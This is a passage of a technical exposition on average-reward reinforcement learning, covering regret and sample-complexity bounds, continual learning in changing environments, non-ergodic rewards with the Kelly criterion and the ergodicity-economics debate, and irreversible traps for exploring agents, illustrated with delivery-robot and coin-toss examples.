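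The constants in UCRL2's upper bound are pessimistic, as a comparison with Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound shows. For any algorithm there are environments in which the expected regret after T steps is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, if S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, this means that no algorithm can guarantee an average shortfall below 0.01 in fewer than 4,500 steps, while the upper bound for UCRL2 is 350 trillion steps. Regret theorems are much more useful for showing how learning time grows with the size of a problem than for predicting how long a particular robot will take to learn.

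A second bound from the same paper grows only with the logarithm of T, but it depends on the gap between the highest and next-highest gains. It also depends on the return mixing time of individual policies, with half that gap as the tolerance. For the careful robot, the tolerance is 1/42 and the return mixing time is 66 steps.

### Mixing time, diameter, span and transient time

The same choice of quantities arises when an agent learns from a simulator, where the sample complexity is the number of simulated steps needed to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best. Jin and Sidford (2021), in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, assume that every policy mixes within $t_{mix}$ steps. They prove that about $t_{mix}/\varepsilon^3$ samples per state and action are enough, and that methods that fix their sample sizes in advance need at least about $t_{mix}/\varepsilon^2$.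 *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a method that matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

A bound on the largest mixing time has to hold even for policies that nobody would use. If one policy alternates between two states forever, the largest mixing time is infinite, however good and simple the best policy is. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) replaces the mixing time with H, the span of an optimal policy's bias. About $H/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair are enough, as long as some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. H is at most the diameter and at most a fixed multiple of the largest mixing time, so the new bound is at least as good as the old ones, ignoring constants.

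Without that condition on reachability, the span can be far too small to reflect how many samples a learner needs. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step with a one-in-a-million chance each time of falling into a state where the reward is always zero. The best policy takes the 0.5, and every bias under it is zero, so its span H is zero. But a learner needs about a million samples of the risky action to see one fall, and until then that action looks twice as good. Zurek and Chen therefore add a transient-time parameter B, the longest expected time, over all policies and starting states, that the agent spends in states it will eventually leave for good. Here B is a million. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, $(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state and action are enough in any finite environment and necessary in some.

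The four quantities can differ a good deal even for the robot:

| Quantity | Original robot | Robot with the slow mechanic | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mixing time of any policy | 6 | 1.4 million | Some policy never mixes |
| Diameter D | 10 | 1 million | The agent can't get from some state to another |
| Span H of the best policy's bias | 1.7 | 333,000 | Never, with finitely many states and actions |
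| Transient time B | 4 | 1 million | Never, with finitely many states and actions |

Regret bounds in terms of the span have improved in the same way, although the best rate may apply only after a very long run. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* defines an algorithm's burn-in cost as the number of steps before its regret grows at the optimal rate, $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithmic factors. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* gave the first practical algorithm that reaches this rate without knowing the span, but its burn-in cost is $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, or about 2 × 10²⁷ steps for the three-state robot. The newer paper's algorithm has a burn-in cost of $H^2S^3A$, or 150 steps for the robot, which would fall to 90 if the algorithm knew the span. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison.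 Both burn-in costs are stated in terms of the span and the size of the problem, without a mixing time.

### Optimal regret without a mixing assumption

Analyses of policy-gradient methods long needed stronger assumptions than the analysis of UCRL2. They usually assumed that the state distribution under every policy approaches its stationary distribution at some common exponential rate. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, proved regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, under the unichain assumption alone, which allows transient states and chains that cycle forever between groups of states.

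Powell, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Average Reward MDPs Without Mixing*, present what they describe as the first efficient method of this kind that does not depend on the mixing time. They assume instead that the agent's data covers the environment well enough and that there is one state to which every policy returns within a finite expected time.

What happens after each return to that state doesn't depend on what came before. The stretches between returns are therefore independent samples, and the gain is the expected reward per stretch divided by the expected length of a stretch. The careful robot returns to the depot every three steps on average and makes one delivery each time, so its gain is 1/3. The algorithm uses this structure by collecting data in episodes of random length.

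A robot that finishes every trip in exactly one step satisfies the second assumption because it returns to the depot every other step, even though its chain never mixes. The robot with the slow mechanic also satisfies the assumption. But if that robot always hurries, it takes about 200,000 steps on average to return to the depot, and a learner that waits for fresh starts has to wait that long for each one. The theorem shows that learning doesn't require convergence to a stationary distribution, though slow movement between states can still make learning slow.

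### When the environment itself changes

Jaksch and colleagues also considered an environment that changes a known number of times. They restart UCRL2 on a schedule so that it discards old data. For ten successive environments over a million steps, it restarts 464 times, and the last stretches are about 6,400 steps long. They compare the agent with the best policy for each period, so the target gain can change between periods. If there are ℓ environments in T steps, the bound on the average shortfall is proportional to $(\ell/T)^{1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound shrinks over time if the changes eventually stop or become rare. If the environment keeps changing once every thousand steps, ℓ grows in proportion to T and the bound does not fall.

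Continual change can also remove the gain itself. Consider a chain that moves to state A at step t with probability

$$p_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac25\sin(\ln t)$$

and otherwise to B, whichever state it is in now. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The probability drifts between 0.1 and 0.9, and the drift keeps slowing down, since $p_t$ changes by at most about 0.4/t per step. The expected average after T steps is very nearly

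$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sqrt2}{5}\,\sin\!\left(\ln T-\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

This is 0.78 after 5,650 steps, 0.22 after 131,000 and 0.78 again after 3 million. It keeps swinging between these values forever, so it has no limit.

After a single step, this chain's distribution no longer depends on its starting state. If the drift stopped at any moment, the chain would from then on have a mixing time of one step and a well-defined gain. While the drift continues, the chain has no stationary distribution to approach, so its mixing time is undefined. Waiting longer for the average to settle therefore doesn't help the owner, whereas it would if the mixing time were merely long.

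A long-run average reward still exists under many kinds of change. For example, if demand for deliveries rises every morning and falls every evening in the same way, the average over whole days converges. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies changing environments by the scope of the change (which parts of the environment it affects) and by what drives it.

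### Folding the change into a larger process

One defense of the gain is that a changing environment is a fixed one with part of its state missing. Suppose an agent has two actions, one paying 1 and the other 0, and the payoffs swap with probability 1/1000 at each step. The rewards change over time if the state leaves out which action currently pays, but including that information makes the process an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed probabilities. Always taking the first action then has a gain of 1/2.

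The reply is correct, but the larger process mixes only as fast as its slowest part, so this one takes 347 steps to mix. It also has many more states. Twenty independent conditions with two values each make about a million combinations. And some changes can't be written as a return to an earlier condition. The drifting chain becomes a fixed process only if the state includes the number of steps so far, and then it never visits any state twice. Every state is transient, so there is still no stationary distribution, and the average still swings.

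One can describe even a learner as following a single fixed policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from its whole history of actions and observations to the probabilities of its next action, which makes an agent the same thing as a policy. But the state is then the entire history, which grows at every step and never recurs.

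In the two-action example, a simple learner that repeats its last action if it gave a reward of 1, and otherwise switches, is enough. It misses the reward only on steps when a swap happens, so from the second step on its expected reward is 0.999 per step. The combined chain of learner and environment still takes about 350 steps to mix, but the expected reward reaches its long-run level almost immediately, because adapting makes the agent's reward nearly independent of the part of the environment that changes slowly.

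### Agents that never stop learning

Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a function of its history and use this to define when a problem calls for continual learning. They start with a basis, a set of simple behaviours such as those produced by every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one of these behaviours after each new experience. An agent reaches the basis if, in at least one possible history, it settles on a single behaviour for good. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents reaches the basis.

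Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. If the basis in the two-action example contains only "always take the first" and "always take the second", the best agent has to keep switching between them, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "repeat the last action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch", the best agent can adopt that rule on the first day and never change it, so the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prove a general version of it. They argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what designers can include.

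The experiment used ten tasks on a grid, and at each step the task had a 0.001 chance of changing. The agent wasn't told which task was active. Two versions of Q-learning were compared, differing only in how far they moved a value estimate after each new reward. One always moved it a tenth of the way, while the other moved it less and less and eventually stopped. Over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average.

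The definition works with any bounded measure of performance and does not replace the gain with another objective. This experiment uses the average reward as its measure. Although the definition includes no time scale, the active task in the experiment takes about 1,280 steps to mix if each change draws one of the ten tasks at random.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a reason to expect such problems even if nothing in the world is really changing. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent, so it seems to the agent to change unpredictably. An agent with room for only one of the two constant behaviours is in this position. The process that swaps the payoffs is fixed, but the agent can't represent it and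 has to keep correcting itself.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* objects that researchers usually impose such limits on an agent by hand, which can be arbitrary and can hide the benefits of making the agent larger. It instead derives the limit from the agent being part of the environment, so the limit applies whatever the agent's capacity. The big world hypothesis is a claim about agents and worlds rather than an objective, but it makes it less plausible that anyone could write down the larger fixed process, let alone wait for it to mix. The hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. Behdin and colleagues give the example of checkers, which a program has solved completely, so more learning can't improve its results.

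### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy want to replace the gain altogether. Like Behdin and colleagues, they object that the usual assumptions about Markov decision processes require an agent to be able to return to earlier situations, which a real agent can't do. They instead use a history process, an environment whose next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. What remains after any history h is a new environment, which they call a world, so an agent that acts for T steps meets T worlds.

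They then ask whether the agent would have done better in those worlds by systematically changing its behaviour. A deviation φ is such a change, for instance "whatever policy you would have chosen, use policy π instead". If σ is the agent's learning rule and $h_t$ its history at time t, the deviation regret is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\phi(\sigma),h_t\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\sigma,h_t\right]\right)$$

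where H now stands for an evaluation horizon, not a span. The first expectation is what the agent would collect over the next H steps if it deviated from time t on, and the second is what it collects if it carries on. If the regret for every deviation in a chosen set goes to zero, the agent is hindsight rational with respect to that set. The learner that repeats what paid passes easily against both constant policies, since each would earn about half as much in the worlds it meets.

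None of this requires a stationary distribution, but the designer has to choose γ and H, which reintroduces a time scale. Bowling and Elelimy suggest making H long enough for $\gamma^H$ to be small. With γ = 0.99, it falls below 0.01 after 459 steps. The earlier upgrade, which costs 100 and adds 0.001 to every later reward, is a heavy loss over 459 steps, so an agent incurs no regret for never buying it, even if it runs for a billion steps. The upgrade is worth buying only if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 100,000 steps, the same threshold as for any other discounted objective.

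Bowling and Elelimy respond to several objections to deviation regret. One is that nobody can observe what a deviation would have earned. They reply that the agent can estimate this by reweighting its own data, as long as it acts randomly enough to try the deviation's actions occasionally. They accept another objection, that the measure doesn't rank agents. Two agents end up in different situations, so the one with lower regret isn't necessarily better. For instance, a robot that breaks down permanently on its first day has no regret on any later day, because no deviation could earn anything. Deviation regret can show whether an agent makes good use of the situations it is in, but an owner choosing between two agents needs a different measure.

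### Policies that an agent has time to assess

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, take a middle position. They keep the gain but compare the agent only with policies whose gain one could estimate in the time available. The reward averaging time of a policy is the smallest number τ such that, after every history and for every T,

$$\left|\,\text{expected } T\text{-step average}-\text{gain}\,\right|\le\frac{\tau}{T}$$

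For a policy in a Markov decision process with a single gain, τ is at most the span of the bias. For the careful robot, τ is 14/9, and for the chain that switches between A and B once in a million steps, τ is 250,000. Unlike the span, τ is defined even when the environment depends on the whole history.

Their agent remembers only a short summary of its history and uses Q-learning with a discount factor that rises towards 1. If the summary contains everything needed to predict the value of each action, the agent's regret grows no faster than

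$$\left(\sqrt{SA}+\tau\right)T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau^5$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of possible summaries and τ belongs to the best policy based on them. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear, and neither does its mixing time. If the summary loses information, the agent's long-run average falls short of the best by at most four times the resulting error in its predictions.

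In their example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and slow service is free. New customers come less often if any of the last twelve had to wait a long time. Always serving fast is best, but serving a few customers faster barely changes the longest wait among the last twelve, so an agent that tests a small change sees no benefit and stays slow. In results averaged over 200 simulations, the Q-learning agent eventually learned that its speed affected later demand, and its profit rose.

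After T steps, Dong and colleagues' agent does nearly as well as policies whose averaging time is a small fraction of $T^{1/5}$, which is 16 after a million steps and 251 after a trillion. Reaching an averaging time of 250,000 would take about 10²⁷ steps, so the guarantee is of no practical use for slow policies. The method can handle an environment too large to describe, but its guarantee also requires the average reward to settle. Dong and colleagues define the gain as the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. This level exists even for the drifting chain, where it is 0.22, but the average keeps moving away from it, so the averaging time is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

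### Tracking instead of converging

Behdin and colleagues argue that most agents in use face continual change and should go on learning whenever they still receive a reward signal. They list four sources of change after deployment, and each makes a different demand on anyone who wants to restore a fixed process:

| Source of change | Example | What a fixed process would have to include |
|---|---|---|
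| The agent's own actions | A recommendation system alters its users' tastes | The tastes, and the effect of each recommendation on them |
| Outside events | Seasons, worn hardware, new regulations | The date, the wear, and the odds of each future rule |
| Changing goals | Owners revise their priorities or safety limits | The current reward function, and the odds of each later one |
| Novelty | Situations absent from all training | Events that nobody has listed |

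The first two can often be met, at least roughly. The third is awkward even in principle, because an average of rewards earned under different goals may not measure anything the owner wants at any time. The fourth can't be met. Behdin and colleagues recommend replacing average reward with measures that assume less about the environment, such as deviation regret.

Estimating a single number, such as the average payoff of an action, shows why it can help an agent to keep learning. A convergent learner averages all the rewards it has seen, so if the payoff changes after a million steps, its error takes another million steps to halve. A tracking learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward. With α = 0.1, its error halves in seven steps.

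Tracking has a cost when nothing changes. If the reward is 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, the tracking estimate never stops jittering and has a standard deviation of 0.11, while the full average after a million steps has one of 0.0005. When the payoff drifts at random, with variance q per step, and single rewards have variance σ², the mean squared error for small α is about

$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{q}{2\alpha}$$

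The first term is the jitter, and the second is the delay in following the drift. The best choice is α = √q/σ. If the payoff typically moves by 0.001 per step and σ is 0.5, then α should be 0.002, which amounts to a memory of about 500 steps. A tracking agent has its own time scale, which depends on how fast the environment changes and how noisy the rewards are. Designers rarely know either in advance. Behdin and colleagues point to methods that learn the step size as they run, and report that two widely used optimisers, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for this in a simple test.

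Tracking can outperform a fixed policy even when the environment doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton and others, who showed this for agents whose observations don't reveal the full state. Such an agent can do better by adjusting to its current situation than by settling on one compromise for every situation. Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A policy that stopped learning before deployment failed as the friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

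One objection to agents that keep learning is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes around it. That is a fair point about long deployments, but it doesn't show that the learning agent is safer, since each update can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch on if the learner misbehaves. The monitoring has to be fast, because at Cursor Tab's pace of updates, developers have already replaced any policy tested more than two hours ago.

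## Environments in which one run need not match the average

When a fixed policy produces a Markov chain with finitely many states and one recurrent class, the average reward of a single run eventually settles at the gain. In other environments, it may never do so, however long the run. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic if the expected reward at every step equals the long-run average along every run.

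This condition is so strict that the careful robot violates it by starting at the depot, because its expected reward on the first step is 0 and its gain is 1/3. Baumann and colleagues therefore also define asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the two averages to agree only in the limit as the step number grows. They prove that a finite chain has this property if it is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class. People use "non-ergodic" for at least three situations: a policy with several recurrent classes, a failure from which the agent can't recover, and rewards that multiply.

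### Several recurrent classes

Suppose a robot's first step determines where it will work from then on. With probability 0.6 it goes to a district where it earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and with probability 0.4 to one where it earns 0.3. Its gain from the starting state is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Each run's average reward converges to either 0.8 or 0.3, so it never converges to the gain.

This chain has no mixing time, because Zurek and Chen define the mixing time only for policies with a unique stationary distribution, and here every mixture of the two districts' stationary distributions is also stationary. The distributions of two robots in different districts stay at distance 1 forever.

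The expected average still settles almost immediately. If the first step gives no reward, the expected T-step average is 0.6(T − 1)/T, which is within 0.01 of the gain after 60 steps. The earlier span bound also holds if each starting state has its own gain, because a state's gain equals the expected gain of the next state. However, the standard deviation of one run's average is about 0.245, and it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. The average across 1,000 such robots should be close to 0.6, but someone who owns only one needs to know both possible averages and their odds.

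If the robot switched districts once in a trillion steps, the chain would have a single recurrent class and a gain of 0.55 from every start. It would count as asymptotically ergodic, yet its first million steps would look the same as if the robot never switched. In any realistic deployment, completely separate districts and metastable regions with extremely rare switches present the same problem.

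Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that its owner might deploy in a small town or a big city, which pose different risks. A policy chosen for its average over both places may not be the best in either. Suppose one policy earns 9 in the town and 0 in the city, another earns 4 and 6, and a compromise earns 7 and 5. If both places are equally likely, the compromise has the highest average, 6. A robot that recognises where it is can earn 9 in the town and 6 in the city. In a finite Markov decision process, one policy attains the highest gain from every starting state, so the compromise is needed only if the robot can't tell the places apart or can't represent a policy that treats them differently.

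### A robot that someone can destroy

Baumann and colleagues' main example of an unrecoverable failure involves another delivery robot, which earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% risk that someone will wreck the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route therefore earns 9 points per step until the robot is wrecked, and the safe route earns 4.

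The direct route has a gain of zero, because a robot that always takes it will eventually meet its end and earn nothing afterwards. Its expected total after n trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}90\times0.99^k=8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n)$$

A robot on the safe route earns 40 points in the time one direct trip takes. The direct route has the higher expected total for about the first 1,900 steps, although 85% of the robots that take it no longer exist by then. Over 1,000 steps, it earns about 5,650 points on average, compared with 4,000 for the safe route. This lead doesn't depend on a few lucky robots, because for about the first 1,530 steps, a robot on the direct route is more likely than not to be ahead of a robot on the safe route.

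The chain for the direct route has a mixing time of 138 trips, or 1,380 steps, by which point three quarters of the robots have been destroyed. It has only one recurrent class, the destroyed state, and is aperiodic, so it is asymptotically ergodic by Baumann and colleagues' theorem. The expected reward approaches zero, and so does every run's average. The chain doesn't meet the strict definition, because the first trip has an expected reward of 89 points while the long-run average is zero. It also doesn't meet the usual definition of an ergodic Markov chain, which requires that the chain can get from any state to any other.

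The safe route, by contrast, has two recurrent classes, because an intact robot works forever and a destroyed one stays destroyed. The theorem therefore applies to the route on which the robot is eventually destroyed, but not to the safe one. Asymptotic ergodicity means that the two averages eventually agree, but this does not make a route good, since both averages may converge to zero.

The safe route already has the higher ordinary gain, 4 against 0. It also has the higher discounted value if the effective horizon is longer than about 1,200 steps. The direct route looks better on expected points per trip, 89 against 80, because that measure ignores the later trips that a destroyed robot can't make. The error comes from the short horizon rather than from taking expectations. It also depends on the loss being permanent. If the owner could replace the robot at once for less than 4,910 points,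 the direct route would have the higher gain.

### Rewards that multiply

Expected wealth is a poor guide to a typical run in a coin-toss game that Baumann and colleagues also discuss. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and stakes everything it has on every toss. Heads raises its wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round.

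After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although only one is above 100. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, but median wealth is 0.52 and only 14% of runs end above 100. More than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 runs.

The rewards here depend on the wealth collected so far. Including wealth in the state makes the process Markov again, but the process then has infinitely many states, unbounded rewards and no stationary distribution, so the earlier bounds don't apply.

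Average-reward reinforcement learning doesn't help, because it takes the expectation before letting time go to infinity. The expected average reward over T rounds is

$$\frac{100\,(1.05^T-1)}{T}$$

which grows without limit. If the agent can choose what share of its wealth to stake, staking everything maximises this at every horizon. Dropping the expectation and using the average reward along one run isn't enough either. A run that loses nearly all of its 100 has an average reward of about −100/T, which approaches zero, the same as for an agent that never plays.

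The growth rate does tell them apart. It is the long-run average change in the logarithm of wealth, which for a stake of share F is

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+0.1F-0.2F^2\right)$$

Typical wealth grows fastest at F = 0.25, by about 0.6% per round. Gamblers call this choice the Kelly criterion. Typical wealth shrinks when F is above 0.5.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
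|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 25 million | 50,000 |
| 50% | 5 × 10¹² | 100 |
| 100% | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |

In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. In 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds, its median final wealth was 0.00025 and its mean was 115. If the agent always staked the same share of its wealth, that median implies a share of about 69%, which gives an expected final wealth of about 4 × 10¹⁶. The mean over a million further runs was only about 48,000. The runs that determine the expected value are so rare that an agent can't estimate it by playing.

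### Three remedies and the tasks used to test them

One remedy is an ergodicity transformation, a function h of accumulated reward whose expected change per step equals its average change per step along a single run. For the coin toss, h is the logarithm. When Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on changes in the logarithm of wealth, median final wealth rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. Both figures are consistent with an agent that stakes about a tenth of its wealth, well below the best share. In some training runs the agent got stuck staking nothing.

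When nobody knows the right function, the algorithm learns one from data. It estimates how the variance v of the rewards depends on the accumulated total x, then sets

$$h(x)=\int^x\frac{1}{\sqrt{v(u)}}\,du$$

so that the changes in h(x) have roughly constant variance. In the coin toss, the variance is proportional to the square of wealth, so the integral gives the logarithm. The learned function also worked in this game. Baumann and colleagues report improvements on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on reacher, where it moves a simulated arm to a target. The method needs a recorded sequence of returns before it can learn the transformation, and the transformation can't yet vary with the agent's state or action.

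Another remedy, from Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, adds an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight it gets. In theory, if wealth in state i has drift μᵢ and volatility σᵢ, the growth rate is

$$\sum_i d_i\left(\mu_i-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}\right)$$

where dᵢ is the state's stationary probability. The subtracted term is the penalty for volatility that expected wealth leaves out. The derivation assumes that the underlying chain is aperiodic and can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that someone can destroy.

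In practice, the algorithm adds up the rewards in a window of N steps, takes the Nth root of the absolute value and restores the sign. This compresses large rewards, but it is a crude measure of growth. With N = 10, a sum of 1,000 becomes 2.0, while sums of 0.001 and −0.001 become 0.5 and −0.5, so a negligible change around zero has a large effect. An agent trained on this estimate alone learned to win the coin toss. With various values of λ, the method also did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning on benchmarks that included cart-pole and lunar lander. It works only with a finite set of actions, and both λ and N need tuning.

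Temporal training, the remaining approach, keeps the rewards the same but makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, and the results multiply. Suppose a safe action leaves wealth unchanged and a risky one multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risk when p is below 0.56, while one that maximises growth takes it only when p is below 0.44. Standard training produces the first threshold, and temporal training moves the agent towards the second.

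However, repetition alone doesn't change which action has the higher expected wealth. The method seems to work partly because long winning streaks are too rare to appear in training, so it might work less well with enough training. Researchers tested it on simple choices of this kind and on the coin toss. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods are still limited to relatively simple environments, and that nobody has a principled measure of how non-ergodic a task is.

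### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin toss comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme developed by Ole Peters and collaborators at the London Mathematical Laboratory. The programme criticizes expected utility theory, in which each person assigns a subjective value, or utility, to every level of wealth and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that this theory rests on a "pernicious error". An expectation averages over possible outcomes, as if people could share wealth with copies of themselves in parallel universes, but a person lives through only one sequence of events. Peters proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. On this view, someone can seem bold when gains and losses are added to their wealth and cautious when they multiply it, without any change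 in personality.

Peters is right that an expectation describes what people get if they pool their wealth. Suppose three agents each bet all their wealth on a separate coin flip every round, then split the total equally. Their typical wealth grows by about 1.6% per round, although each would go broke alone. With 1,000 agents, the growth rate is almost 5%. A company that can pool the results of many agents may therefore want each to take risks that would ruin an agent acting alone.

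But in a supplement to *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory covers one-time choices by one person, with no averaging over time or people. Only one outcome happens, and the expected utility is just a number for comparing options. The standard justifications derive the theory from conditions on consistent preferences, without assuming ergodicity. The theory doesn't recommend staking everything on the coin toss either. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would decline even a single toss at full stake, since ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 is negative.

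Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Option A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving almost nothing. Option B multiplies wealth by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance per round of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. In powers of ten, the growth rate per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so A's is higher. But B leaves $10 million with a probability of about 99.97%. A defender of growth rates could answer that they are meant for long runs. A does eventually get ahead, but the chance that it has done so reaches one half only after about 6,900 rounds.

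The growth criterion therefore has its own problem with finite horizons. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) prefer whichever process is almost certain to be ahead after enough time. In the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth needs about 870 rounds to have a 95% chance of doing better than by not playing. Peters and Adamou accept expectations of ergodic quantities when the observation time is long compared with the mixing time. Even then, a single run can be far from its expected average, as with the chain that switches once in a million steps.

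Peters and Adamou show that maximising growth and maximising expected utility give the same choices if the utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Their further claim, that people who maximise the expectation of any other utility function are certain to lose utility over time, is too strong. For example, someone with the utility function −1/wealth, which is more cautious than the logarithm, would stake about 12% of their wealth on each toss. Their wealth would typically grow by 0.47% per round, and their utility would rise with it.

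Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth optimisation with expected utility theory for someone who divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset's expected return exceeds the safe asset's by m and its volatility is σ, the growth rate is highest when the share in the risky asset is m/σ². Under a standard family of utility functions with risk aversion a, the share that maximises expected utility is m/(aσ²). The two shares are equal when a = 1, which is logarithmic utility. With m = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, maximising growth means investing 125% of one's wealth, using borrowed money, while someone with a = 4 would invest 31%.

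Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions and doesn't help with problems such as how much to save and spend over a lifetime. The first criticism seems overstated, since the theory predicts that people's apparent attitudes to risk will change with the way their wealth grows. An experiment in Copenhagen tested this prediction with participants who started with about $150. They made 312 choices between gambles that added to or subtracted from their wealth and 312 between gambles that multiplied it, and they were more cautious with the multiplicative gambles.

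Doctor and colleagues dispute the interpretation. The experimenters paid out only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set, and participants could end with at most about $560. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Peters and Adamou cite later experiments as robust support.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard the programme as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that any general theory of such decisions must include psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* that laboratory experiments have distinguished between the two theories' predictions.

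Much of this dispute is about how people behave, which matters less to someone designing an agent. A designer can choose the logarithm because the agent's rewards compound and it has no one to pool them with, whether or not that explains why people are cautious.

### Traps for a learner

These calculations assume that the probabilities are known. A learner has to discover them, and it may destroy itself in the process. If the delivery robot has time for n direct trips, the direct route is better in expectation when the risk per trip is below about 1.9/n. A robot that doesn't know the risk would need about 1.6n trips without an accident to be 95% confident that it is that low, which is more trips than the deployment allows. In an endless deployment, any risk above zero makes the gain zero, so no record of safe trips could be long enough to justify the direct route. Robots in a large fleet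 could share their records, but the operator would have to accept losing some of them.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent risks missing heaven if it ignores an untried action, and risks hell if it tries it. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action leads to heaven. Any learner makes its first choice with the same probabilities in both, so if the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, its expected loss in at least one of them is at least half a unit per step, however long it runs. In a simulator, the learner can avoid this problem by starting again after a bad choice.

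One response is to require only that the learner be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected discounted reward eventually approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in hell meets this weaker requirement because nothing better is available there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even this requirement is dangerous for agents that meet it in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. If the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

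The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action that remains available. Suppose it tried one of them only n times. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after try n + 1. The agent would never discover this, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. If a course of action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

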